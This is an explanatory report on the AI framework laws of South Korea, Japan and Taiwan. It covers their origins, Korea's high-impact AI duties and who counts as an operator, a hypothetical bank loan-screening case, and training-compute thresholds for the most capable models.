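# AI Framework Laws in South Korea, Japan and Taiwan

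## From voluntary guidelines to framework laws

Between December 2024 and December 2025, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan each passed a general law on artificial intelligence (AI). The laws are South Korea's Act on the Development of AI and Establishment of Trust (the Korean Framework Act), Japan's Act No. 53 of 2025 on promoting AI research, development and use (the Japanese Promotion Act), and Taiwan's Artificial Intelligence Basic Act (the Taiwanese Basic Act). Before these laws, all three governments had steered AI mainly through guidelines and codes that state expected conduct but carry no legal penalty, known as soft law.

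The new laws differ considerably in whom they bind and how they are enforced. Korea's puts enforceable duties on companies, with fines of up to 30 million won (about $21,000). The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* describes these fines as moderate compared with those in other AI laws. Japan's gives businesses a few general duties without penalties, and Taiwan's binds only the government. All three are framework laws, a type of statute that is routine in East Asia and much less common elsewhere.

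### What a framework act is

A framework act, or basic act, sets principles, institutions and government tasks for a field and leaves most of the detail to decrees, plans or later laws. South Korea passed its first in December 1966, for small and medium-sized enterprises. By 2006 it had 43, 21 of them dating from 2000 or later, according to *기본법의 입법모델연구* (Park, 2006), a study of model legislation for the Korea Legislation Research Institute. Park found that these acts consist mostly of programme provisions, which set goals for the state. They seldom affect citizens' rights and duties directly, and when they do, they usually give a general direction and leave the specific rule to a separate act. Park considers them closer to the law of organisation (which body does what) than to the law of conduct.

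Japanese basic acts follow much the same pattern. *「基本法」とは*, a hand-out from Japan's land and transport ministry (MLIT), gives the usual order as purpose, principles and responsibilities, basic measures, and plans. The act often also creates a special body to run the policy.

In *訓示規定の法構造*, the Japanese legal scholar Kitamura (北村, 2023) describes the full regulatory sequence, in which a statute imposes a general duty, an authority orders the individual violator to correct the breach, and criminal liability follows. Many statutes state a duty but provide no means of securing compliance, or only informal administrative guidance or publicity. Lawyers tend to call such duties hortatory. Kitamura attributes this variation to how seriously legislators wanted the result.

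An act's title is a poor guide to what type of law it is. Park found no settled criterion for choosing between "framework act" and "promotion act", and concluded that the label largely reflects the drafter's own view of the bill. Japan's Promotion Act is therefore still a framework law, although its title lacks the word "basic". *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case, describes it as a "fundamental law". A framework act can also include penalties. *'기록물' 기본법의 필요성 검토* (Park and Kim, 2024), a paper on whether Korea needs a framework act for public records, reproduces a model outline whose last chapter is for penalties where the subject needs them.

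The Korean Framework Act took up that option by allowing the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) to investigate companies, issue corrective orders (binding instructions to stop or repair a breach) and fine companies that ignore them. This is why the Taiwanese copyright scholar Chang Chung-hsin (章, 2026), in *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護*, groups Korea with the European Union as hard-law jurisdictions, and Japan with the United States, Britain and Singapore as soft-law ones. The grouping is fair on the text of the laws but reflects practice less well, since Korea generally defers investigations and fines for at least a year from January 2026.

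A framework act does not outrank other statutes, although people often assume it does. The Japanese ministry's hand-out is somewhat ambiguous on this point, because it describes basic acts as having the same formal force as any other law but also a certain superiority over other laws in their field. Park and Kim are firmer about Korea, where they say only the constitution ranks above a statute. A specific law therefore applies first, and the framework act fills the gaps.

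Chang reaches a similar conclusion for Taiwan. Article 11 of the Taiwanese Basic Act provides that, where rules on AI development and testing clash with other rules, officials should favour new technologies and services. Chang argues that this cannot free AI developers to train models on copyrighted books, because Taiwan's general statute on legislation gives special laws priority over general ones, and copyright law is the special law. Article 1 of the official text, the Presidential Office's *人工智慧基本法* (2026), also provides that other laws govern whatever the Act leaves open. A hospital or bank that wants to use AI in Taiwan therefore still has to look mainly to medical or financial law.

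Legislatures pass framework laws with few duties partly because these laws are addressed mainly to the government itself. Park and Kim list the functions of a framework law: giving a policy field one direction, keeping that direction when governments change, instructing the executive, and signalling priorities to the public. None of these requires imposing duties on companies.

Framework laws also have a political appeal, because a bill that mostly assigns work to ministries gives industry little to oppose and leaves the hardest questions to a later stage that draws less attention. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that South Korea's legislature left to presidential decree the computing threshold for the most capable systems, the detailed criteria for "high-impact" AI, and the size at which a foreign company must appoint a local representative. Japan's law requires the government to take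 legislative and financial measures on AI, which, as White & Case points out, leaves room for stricter rules later.

Park warned that abstract wording leaves ministries wide discretion, and that rivalry between ministries can strip an act of its purpose when the implementing laws are negotiated. In Japan, some researchers speak of legislative "inflation" as members of parliament sponsor more and more basic and promotion acts. *「基本法類」の構造分析* (Miyazaki, 2017) starts from this complaint. Chang considers the absence of rights in relation to AI the Taiwanese Basic Act's greatest defect, more serious than its lack of penalties. Park would probably answer that programme provisions still carry legal meaning because a legislature debated and adopted them, though their force is indirect and courts cannot compel compliance.

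### Three routes from guidelines to statute

#### Japan

Japan started from general values. In March 2019 the government adopted its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, seven non-binding principles covering human dignity, education, privacy, security, fair competition, accountability and innovation.

As president of the G7 group of industrial democracies in 2023, Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process, a negotiation on common expectations for developers of advanced AI. That October, the G7 leaders issued eleven guiding principles and a longer code of conduct. Under these documents, developers should test their systems for risks before and after release, publish what the systems can and cannot do, protect them against theft, and help users recognise AI-generated content. Companies sign up voluntarily. In April 2024, two Japanese ministries merged several older documents into the AI Guidelines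 for Business, which they revised in March 2025.

Japan legislated because it was lagging in developing and using AI and many people were anxious about the risks, not because companies were flouting the guidelines. The Cabinet Office gives these two reasons on its page about the law, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*. The government sees them as connected, since an anxious public is slow to adopt AI. Ministers repeated the first concern in the national AI plan of December 2025, which describes Japan as behind its peers in investment and slow to bring AI into business and daily life, according to White & Case's summary.

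A study group that the Cabinet Office set up in July 2024 published its interim findings on 4 February 2025. It wanted a stronger central role for the government, official inquiries into serious incidents, and more use of AI by the state. Guidelines for businesses could do little to bring about these changes, because they concerned how the government itself worked. The Act created a headquarters under the prime minister that includes every cabinet member. Japan says it wants to be "the world's most friendly country for developing and utilizing AI", and a promotion act suits that aim better than a set of prohibitions would. Even so, by November 2026 the government had outlined binding duties and penalties for providers of high-performance AI, its term for the most capable general models.

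#### South Korea

Korea's ministry of science published national AI ethics standards in December 2020, with three principles (human dignity, the common good, and technology that fits its purpose) and ten requirements under them. A comprehensive bill followed in 2021, and its title already paired "fostering" AI with a "foundation of trust". It stalled, and the general election of April 2024 put it at risk. Members of the new National Assembly then introduced 20 AI bills, which a subcommittee merged into one in November 2024.

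Unlike ethics standards, South Korea's framework law gave the state a legal basis for supporting AI data centres, training data and start-ups. It also gave the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) authority over companies, including foreign ones whose conduct abroad affects the Korean market or Korean users. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI. They have stricter duties for high-impact AI, meaning systems in listed fields such as health care and energy that may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights.

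The EU's influence is easier to see in the design of Korea's law than in the motive for it. The Future of Privacy Forum describes Korea as the second jurisdiction in the world, after the EU, to enact comprehensive AI legislation, and notes that both laws classify systems by tier and impose transparency duties. But the Korean Act bans no uses of AI outright, sets far lower fines, and devotes much of its text to promoting the industry. The first Korean bill also dates from the same year as the European Commission's original proposal, so the Korean law is not simply a copy.

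#### Taiwan

Taiwan built up its soft law piece by piece. In September 2019 the government issued guidelines for AI research and development, with eight principles that include safety, explainability and human control. In August 2023 the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, issued rules on officials' use of generative AI. Officials may use chatbots for help, but they remain responsible for the judgement and must not enter confidential information. The financial regulator added its own principles in October 2023 and guidelines in June 2024, according to Li and Hsiung in *AI Watch*, a law firm's survey of national rules.

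These documents covered researchers, civil servants and banks, and left the rest of the economy to whatever older laws applied. Legislators had been proposing a general AI law since May 2019, and the government put forward its own draft in July 2024. Its case for the law relied heavily on industrial policy. In *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*, the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) presented the law as a way to move Taiwan beyond its strength in semiconductors towards combined hardware and software, and to protect basic rights.

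Korea's experience may have encouraged Taiwan to regulate lightly. While Taiwan's bill was pending, Chiang and Chan reported in *Lessons from South Korea as Taiwan prepares AI basic law*, published in the trade paper DIGITIMES, that the Korean law had set off disputes over its definitions and whom it regulated. The industry observers they cited wanted a law that promoted the sector without imposing excessive obligations on businesses. In line with those observers' wishes, the resulting law has only 20 articles and, according to an update by Li and Hsiung, places no obligations on the private sector.

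#### The dates

The dates below come from the Future of Privacy Forum for Korea, White & Case and the Cabinet Office for Japan, and MODA and the Presidential Office for Taiwan.

| Law | Passage | Promulgation | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Framework Act | 26 December 2024 | 21 January 2025 | 22 January 2026 |
| Japanese Promotion Act | 28 May 2025 | 4 June 2025 | In part 4 June 2025; in full 1 September 2025 |
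| Taiwanese Basic Act | 23 December 2025 | 14 January 2026 | 14 January 2026 |

Korea passed its law first but brought it into force last, eight days after Taiwan, because Korean companies needed a year's notice and MSIT needed time to write the decree that sets the thresholds. Taiwan's Act required nothing of companies, so it could take effect at once. The Korean text was also still changing. The English version from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026) carries a promulgation date of 20 January 2026, two days before the law took effect.

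### Training compute, safety institutes and two foreign yardsticks

Laws on the most capable AI need some way to pick those models out, and the usual one is training compute: the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, and the totals are so large that laws write them as powers of ten. For the common type of language model there is a handy estimate:

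training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. The 6 comes from the roughly two operations per parameter that each token requires when the model makes its prediction, plus about four more when the training procedure corrects the model. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

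A compute threshold appeals to regulators because a developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts, long before anyone can test the finished model. However, the threshold only measures the computation used in training. A developer with better methods can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a model may stay under the threshold and still do everything the threshold was meant to catch.

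For comparison, Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Under Article 101, providers of general-purpose models face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 53*. The model in the worked example would fall under the EU presumption but not the California law.

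Korea's decree also uses a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, as one of several conditions. Neither Japan's Act nor Taiwan's contains a compute threshold. Korea's maximum fine is several hundred times smaller than the EU's €15 million.

Governments can decide which models to examine by counting operations. To find out what those models can do, they rely on AI safety institutes, public bodies that test AI models and study their risks, usually without any power to punish. Britain set up the first in November 2023. Japan followed in February 2024 and Korea in November 2024, both before they had an AI law. Article 12 of the Korean Framework Act now provides for the Korean institute, while MSIT keeps the powers to inspect and fine. Taiwan's nearest equivalent is MODA's evaluation centre for AI products and systems, which, according to Chang, helps the authorities in each sector decide which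 applications count as high-risk.

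## South Korea's rules for high-impact AI

In South Korea, a company decides for itself, at least at first, whether its AI system is high-impact and therefore subject to extra duties. Earlier bills used the EU's term, "high-risk", but the National Assembly's science committee dropped it when it merged the bills. Sangchul Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, traces the new name to a Canadian bill that lapsed in January 2025. Park teaches law at Seoul National University, sits on the presidential council for AI strategy, and has been arguing for changes to the Act since before it passed, so the article describes the rules in detail but also argues against them.

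### The two-part test

An AI system is high-impact under Article 2 only if it is used in a field that the Act lists and is likely to seriously affect or endanger human life, physical safety or basic rights.

The left-hand column below lists the fields, following the translation in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The right-hand column gives Sangchul Park's summary of what the science ministry, MSIT, counts in each field. MSIT set this out in a guideline on the day the Act took effect and revised it a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released revised high-impact AI decision guidelines* (2026).

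| Field in the Act | What MSIT's January 2026 guideline covers |
|---|---|
| Energy supply | Fully automated electricity supply |
| Drinking water production | Fully automated water supply |
| Provision and use of health care | Services in which medical staff cannot actively intervene |
| Medical devices, including digital ones | Devices in the highest risk class |
| Nuclear materials and facilities | Certain facilities |
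| Biometric data in criminal investigations or arrests | Certain uses |
| Judgements that seriously affect a person's rights and duties, such as hiring and loan screening | Fully automated hiring; certain loan reviews that AI significantly affects |
| Transport vehicles, facilities and systems | Self-driving cars at Level 4 or above, self-navigating ships and aircraft, trains, certain traffic facilities |
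| Public bodies' decisions that affect the public, such as eligibility for services or charges | Certain fully automated decisions on eligibility, ranking and cost |
| Student assessment, from early childhood to secondary school | Level tests, student records and exams in primary and secondary schools |
| Any other field that a presidential decree adds | |

The list is based on what the AI does, whatever industry its owner belongs to. In *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), Lee Geun-woo, a lawyer at the Seoul firm Hwawoo, gives the example of a car-parts maker. If it uses AI to select job applicants, that system is in the hiring field. The entry that names hiring and loan screening introduces them with "such as", which leaves it open-ended, and Lee thinks it could also cover staff appraisals, promotions and insurance underwriting.

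Under MSIT's draft guideline, a company judges seriousness by weighing how essential the right at stake is and how far the AI raises the risk to it, according to the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025). The company may also consider the system's benefits and social acceptability. Lee adds the more practical factors of how often harm might occur, what happens if the system malfunctions, and how much people really intervene. For example, a program that corrects typing errors in CVs and a program that ranks candidates are both used in hiring, but only the ranking program in effect decides who is rejected.

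Human involvement narrows the high-impact category more than any other factor. Sangchul Park finds that the guideline largely excludes systems that are not fully autonomous, such as those that advise a person who then decides. MSIT has said that few systems currently qualify besides self-driving cars at Level 4 or above, which need no human driver, and that the rules are aimed at future risks. Digital Today reported that businesses expect the scope to widen quickly as the technology improves.

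A human signature does not automatically take a system out of the high-impact category. Lee argues that if a recruiter simply copies the AI's ranking, the recruiter's name on the form will hardly prove that a person decided, and that a screen with only an "approve" button may be evidence that the review was a formality. The table also shows that MSIT treats lending more strictly than hiring. It looks for full automation in hiring, but in lending it is enough that AI significantly affects the review. A loan officer's signature should therefore do less to keep a bank's system out of the category than a recruiter's signature does for an employer's system.

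### Who counts as an operator

The duties fall on AI business operators, which are companies, organisations, individuals or public bodies that do business in the AI industry as development operators, use operators or both. A development operator develops AI and provides it to others. A use operator offers AI products or services based on AI that a development operator has provided. The Act also defines two groups without duties. Users receive AI products or services, and affected persons are people whose life, physical safety or basic rights an AI product or service seriously affects.

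The term "use operator" is confusing because it does not cover every company that uses AI, as Lee points out in another column, *우리 회사는 AI를 '쓰는' 쪽 or '제공하는' 쪽* (2026). An online shop whose customers chat with a bot built on an outside model is a use operator, because the customers deal with the AI itself. A film studio that puts AI-generated effects in a film is only a user, because its audience receives a film.

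According to Sangchul Park, MSIT chose this narrow reading because it worried that a broader one would burden every industry. Its guideline therefore leaves out companies that use AI internally to make their own products or services, and companies that sell what an AI has produced.

Sangchul Park gives the example of a company that develops hiring software, a start-up that resells it, an employer that runs it, and a candidate who applies for a job. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer and the employer both have duties meant to protect the candidate. On MSIT's reading of the Korean Act, the developer and the reseller have duties to protect the employer, who is the user, and the employer has none. Similarly, the Act protects hospitals and railway companies more directly than patients and passengers. Park objects that AI affects people regardless of who has a contract.

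This reading also gives some duties to companies that are badly placed to carry them out. Developers and resellers have to monitor systems in use and collect feedback, although they may never meet the people the systems are used to assess, and resellers are often small start-ups. MSIT's guideline on operator duties, prepared with the standards body TTA, partly addresses this problem. Under the guideline, when a system's users are not the people it affects, operators should also consider the affected people in planning user protection. Sangchul Park objects that the Act gives no basis for this, since its text mentions only users.

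A company can become a development operator without training a model from scratch. Lee explains that a buyer does not become one by adjusting a purchased system to improve its performance, and probably does not by adding prompts and a search of company documents to a general model. A company that retrains a general language model on its own data to screen loans probably does become one, because the original developer never intended that use. A company that orders a system from a contractor and controls its design may also count as a development operator.

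The duty guideline treats a company that turns a general-purpose model into a high-impact system as the developer of that system. CCIA (2025), a trade association of technology companies, had asked for a rule of this kind in its comments on the draft decree. It argued that whoever controls the final application can best manage the risk, and that original developers would otherwise be liable for changes they never made. Sangchul Park says MSIT's guidelines leave open whether the maker of the original model still has any duties, and the presidential council has asked the ministry to exclude general-purpose models expressly.

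Article 4 exempts AI developed and used solely for defence or national security, according to a summary of the Act by the law school of NYCU, a university in Taiwan. The exemption does not cover systems that also have civilian uses, or face recognition in ordinary criminal investigations, which is one of the listed fields.

The Act also covers AI systems abroad that affect Korea, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) notes. A foreign operator without an office in Korea must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of four conditions:

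- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year
- AI revenue of at least 10 billion won (about $7 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least 1 million users in Korea in the last three months of that year
- an earlier fine under the Act

The representative's tasks include asking MSIT whether a system is high-impact and helping the operator carry out its duties.

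### Articles 33 to 35, step by step

Articles 33 to 35 contain binding duties, duties to make an effort, and options. Article 27 of the enforcement decree contains some of the detail.

| Provision | Step | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Article 33(1) | Check before launch whether the system is high-impact | Duty |
| Article 33(1) | Ask MSIT to confirm | Optional |
| Article 34(1) | Risk management, explanation, user protection, human oversight, records | Duty |
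| Article 34(2) | Follow the detailed measures in MSIT's notice | MSIT may recommend it |
| Decree, Article 27(1) and (2) | Publish the main points and keep the records for five years | Duty |
| Decree, Article 27(4) | Developer gives a use operator the information it needs | Duty to make an effort |
| Article 35(1) | Assess the effect on basic rights before launch | Duty to make an effort |
| Article 35(2) | State bodies give priority to products that have had an assessment | Duty to consider |

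Under Article 33, the operator reviews its own system by comparing it with the listed fields and then judging how serious its effects are. Lee advises companies to record their reasons even when they conclude that a system is not high-impact, because they may otherwise be unable to prove that they did the review.

An operator that is still unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask MSIT to confirm by submitting an online request with summaries of the product and the training data. The minister may consult an expert committee. Lee warns that an answer can take a long time, so companies should allow for the wait in their launch plans. An operator that accepts that its system is high-impact can skip the request and start meeting its obligations. If a company and the ministry disagree, the courts make the final decision, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science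 and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

There is also a free support desk, which advises companies but does not decide cases. Cho (조, 2026) reported in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* that it had received 461 online queries by late September 2026, 212 of them about the transparency rules. Eight months after the Act took effect, companies were also still unsure how to judge whether an AI system was high-impact.

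Article 34 requires an operator to have a written risk management policy and named people to carry it out, both covering the system from design to retirement. The duty guideline lets small companies give this work to existing staff, though it recommends keeping them separate from the developers. Companies that build on open models often cannot see how a model reaches its results, so the guideline recommends that they concentrate on testing inputs and outputs, watch for published weaknesses, add filters, and be ready to switch to another model.

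**Explanation.** The operator must, as far as is technically feasible, plan how to explain the system's final results, the main criteria behind them, and the outline of its training data. Under the guideline, operators should give a detailed explanation when results seriously affect users' rights, but need only describe the system in general terms when the effects are minor.

**User protection** covers lawful handling of data, testing, monitoring after launch and a way for users to object. When a user objects, a human expert might re-examine the decision or use the system's logs to explain it. But when an employer buys hiring software, the employer is the user, so this procedure does not necessarily help a rejected candidate.

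**Human oversight.** The operator decides when and how people can step in, including how they can stop the system. Nobody has to watch it around the clock. The operator must publish the name and contact details of the person in charge.

**Record-keeping.** Operators must keep evidence of all these measures for five years, and they can use documents they already have. They must also publish the main points of their plans for risk management, explanation and user protection, at their offices or online, leaving out trade secrets. Korea's largest business lobby, the Federation of Korean Industries, objects that much of this is core technical information, so companies can publish little that is useful. It would prefer that the law require developers to give the documents directly to the businesses that build on their systems.

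The federation's proposal addresses a weakness in how the decree divides duties between developers and use operators. If a developer has already taken the first three measures (risk management, explanation and user protection), a use operator that does not substantially change the system is treated as having taken them too. The use operator still has to arrange its own human oversight and records, and Lee says it must be able to show that the developer actually took the three measures. Yet the developer only has to make an effort to cooperate when a use operator asks for information. Lee therefore advises use operators to secure the documents by contract.

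Operators can also meet some or all of these duties by complying with equivalent rules in other laws. The decree allows this for digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships. The Act therefore largely leaves the regulation of some of the most dangerous uses on the list to existing safety law.

In March 2026, MSIT published a draft notice with detailed rules on operators' duties, but it had not adopted the notice by 29 October, according to Park Dong-hae (박, 2026) in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*. Until it does, companies have only the brief wording of the Act and decree and a non-binding guideline to follow. The duties already apply, although MSIT is generally not imposing fines during the grace period.

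**Impact assessment (Article 35).** An operator that offers a product or service using high-impact AI must only "make an effort" (노력하여야 한다) to assess its effect on people's basic rights beforehand, according to the Article as quoted in MSIT's impact assessment guideline. Sangchul Park notes that MSIT cannot order corrections or impose fines if an operator skips the assessment. The main incentive is commercial, because state bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed.

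This provision's weakness matters because it is the only one of these duties that concerns everyone a system affects. MSIT also assigns the duty to use operators, which it interprets as mostly vendors and resellers. Sangchul Park objects that they have to imagine how their customers will use a system, while the EU gives the task to the organisations that use it. From 28 February 2027, a separate Korean law will similarly require public bodies to assess the AI they use.

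### A bank that screens loans with its own AI

Suppose a bank trains a model on its own customers' records and uses it to score every loan application. The system appears to meet both parts of the test, because loan screening is on the list and the scores significantly affect the outcome. But it is uncertain whether the bank is an operator.

At a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, described how a bank that develops its own AI to score loan applicants could argue that it is not an operator under the AI Basic Act (Kim [김], 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). The bank could say that it is not a development operator because it does not provide the AI to others, and not a use operator because it offers customers loans rather than an AI service. It would then have no duty under the Act to tell applicants that an AI was scoring them, and Kang pointed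 out that applicants who do not know this can hardly challenge the result. Kang did not claim that such banks are exempt, but wanted the definition of an operator clarified to rule out that reading.

The bank's argument fits MSIT's guideline fairly well, since the guideline excludes companies that use AI internally for their own products and services, as a lender with its own credit model seems to do. Lee notes that Article 23 of the decree may also exempt companies that use AI only for internal work from the duty to inform users.

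However, there are good arguments that companies using AI in their own work can be operators. The Act names loan screening, and it would be odd if it left out the lenders that do the screening. The decree's exception for internal work also suggests that its drafters thought a company using AI internally could be an operator, since it would otherwise hardly need an exception. MSIT's guidelines are not entirely consistent, as one answer in the duty guideline treats a company that merely runs a system it has bought as a use operator that needs a risk plan. Sangchul Park argues that the natural meaning of "use operator" is a business that uses AI, and that MSIT's guidelines do not bind the courts.

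So a court could well side with the applicant. Until a court rules, a bank can follow the ministry's published reading and do nothing, and an applicant who never learns about the AI is unlikely to sue.

On the ministry's reading, the result also depends on how the bank organises its business, even if the applicant faces the same model. If the bank buys the model from a software company, that company is an operator and must manage the risks, explain the results and keep records, though it owes these duties to the bank. If a technology affiliate in the same financial group builds the model, the affiliate is a separate legal entity and may count as a provider. If the bank's own staff build it, there may be no operator.

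Financial regulation fills part of the gap. The regulator introduced updated guidelines on AI in finance in June 2026 (Financial Services Commission, *FSC Holds Meeting on AX with Financial Companies*, 2026). They took effect on 22 June and make bank employees, not the AI, responsible for final decisions (Asia Business Daily, *Government to Fully Support AX in Finance*, 2026). The guidelines make it harder for a bank to blame its software, but they do not settle whether the bank has duties to applicants under the Framework Act.

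In October 2026, the Federation of Korean Industries sent MSIT 19 requests for changes to the Act, with in-house AI first. Many companies now build AI for their own staff and affiliates, and the Act is unclear on whether they have the same duties as companies that sell AI to the public. Corporate groups have the added problem that each affiliate is a separate legal entity. The federation wants the law to treat in-house AI differently from customer-facing services, and to count sharing between affiliates as internal use if the group meets security and management requirements.

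| | Kang Ji-won | Federation of Korean Industries |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | In-house AI may escape the Act | In-house AI may have the same duties as AI sold to customers |
| Example | A bank's own loan-screening model | AI that a company shares with its staff and affiliates |
| Who loses | Loan applicants | Companies that build their own tools |
| Request | Define operators and their duties clearly | Separate in-house AI that is not high-impact from outside services |

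A single amendment could resolve both complaints by exempting ordinary in-house tools and making companies responsible for any high-impact system they use, even if they don't provide it to anyone. The federation asked for relief only for in-house AI that is not high-impact, so its main request would not help the bank. The amendment would need to handle sharing between affiliates more carefully. If the law treated all such sharing as internal use, a financial group's technology company could pass a credit model to the group's bank, and the technology company might no longer be an operator either.

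Kang also raised cases where the field itself is unclear, such as setting insurance premiums, automated investing, and personnel decisions other than hiring. Some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" category for systems that might harm consumers but are not high-impact.

### AI that manages workers

A bill from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and other lawmakers would settle the question about personnel decisions by adding to the high-impact category AI that significantly influences how companies place workers, assign them tasks and manage them. It covers both employees and people who supply labour without being employees, according to An (안, 2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Its sponsors are concerned about excessive control over workers and job security. The bill was one of nine to amend the Act that lawmakers introduced between 22 June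 and 3 August 2026, and was still pending in August.

As An describes it, the bill would extend the list of fields but not change who counts as an operator. An employer that built its own system to allocate shifts could argue, like the bank, that it uses the AI but provides it to nobody. The new entry would mainly bind companies that sell such software to employers. Platforms might be an exception, because the drivers and couriers who receive jobs through an app could count as its users. The EU also goes further on emotion recognition at work, which its AI Act bans, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025).

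### What the government plans to change

In September 2026 the government was revising the guideline on high-impact AI to make the criteria more specific and clarify what operators must do to manage risks and protect users, according to Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that Korea needed responsible development more than a slower pace. A better guideline would help companies classify their systems, but the dispute about the bank is over the wording of the Act, which a guideline cannot change.

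The presidential council has therefore also asked MSIT to prepare amendments to the Act. These would make the Act protect the "affected person" rather than the "user", and divide duties more clearly between developers, distributors and businesses that use AI. MSIT has formed a task force to draft them. Sangchul Park, whose draft served as a model for the council's plan, questions how much of it will survive in the ministry's bill. Park would require impact assessments from public bodies first, to avoid burdening every industry at once. This would leave a private bank's credit model to financial regulation.

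## South Korea's safety duties for the most capable models

Article 32 of the Korean Framework Act applies based on how much computation the developer used to train a system, while the rules on high-impact AI depend on what the system does. Article 32 can therefore cover a general chatbot that belongs to none of the fields listed for high-impact AI. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a system can be both high-performance and high-impact, in which case its operator has to follow both sets of rules. One example could be a very large model that a software company sells to banks for screening loans.

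Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation* called South Korea the first country with formal safety requirements for the most capable models. The EU and California had already legislated, so this is right only if "country" excludes them.

### Three tests

The Act itself sets one condition. As the legal directory Chambers summarises it, Article 32 applies to operators of AI systems whose cumulative training compute exceeds a threshold in a presidential decree. The decree supplied the number and added two more conditions, and an operator has safety duties only if its AI meets all three:

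- at least 10^26 operations of cumulative training compute
- the use of state-of-the-art AI technology
- a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety and basic rights

The second and third tests can therefore exclude models but not add them. A model above the compute threshold could stop qualifying once newer models make its technology ordinary, and a weather-forecasting model of the same size would probably not meet the risk test.

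According to Asia Business Daily, MSIT considered the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 and California's of 10^26 when setting its own, and has indicated that it may adjust its threshold. It chose the higher figure, 10^26. An article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, presents this choice as part of a wider effort to apply the Act to as few companies as possible.

MSIT's criteria do not name the models they cover. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that only "a very limited set of advanced models" would come under the rule. Outsiders cannot easily tell which ones, because AI companies usually keep their training compute secret.

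### Counting the operations

By the standard estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens, a model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens falls just short of the line:

6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25

With 20 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. A model of this size reaches the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, so a developer planning to use 17 trillion could stay outside Article 32 by cutting its training text by a few per cent, probably with little loss of ability in the model.

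The estimate assumes that every token passes through every parameter. In many large models, known as mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only some of the parameters. The formula should count only those active parameters. If one in eight of the trillion parameters is active, training on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and the developer would need roughly 133 trillion tokens to reach the Korean threshold.

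| Model with one trillion parameters | Estimated total | At or over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 15 trillion tokens, one in eight parameters active | 1.1 × 10^25 | No |
| 15 trillion tokens, then fine-tuning on 10 billion | 9.006 × 10^25 | No |
| 15 trillion tokens, then further training on 2 trillion | 1.02 × 10^26 | Yes |

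The decree sets the threshold as a total of 10^26 operations, however long the training takes. Some English accounts of the Act, including one by the law firm ZwillGen, wrongly give it as 10^26 operations "per second", which would measure a computer's speed.

According to Baker Botts, MSIT's September 2025 drafts accepted theoretical estimation as one way of measuring compute. In August 2026 the ministry was consulting on a draft notice with more detailed counting rules. Unlike the guidelines, the notice would be binding. The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, described and criticised the draft in *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서*.

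Under the draft, the total includes all computation related to training, including data preprocessing and fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behavior that scores well, would presumably count too. The simple formula leaves it out, so a developer that uses it heavily has to add that computation separately.

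Operators may exclude computation that did not materially contribute to the AI's performance. BSA objects that the draft leaves "material" undefined. A run that crashed and produced nothing seems easy to exclude, but it is less clear whether a trial run can be excluded if the developer used it to choose settings for the final model.

Under the draft, an operator that "substantially modifies" another company's AI so that it becomes subject to Article 32 takes on all the article's duties, including assessing risks from the original training. BSA points out that such an operator usually has no access to the original training data or test results. The original developer has no duties under Article 32 because its own model was below the threshold.

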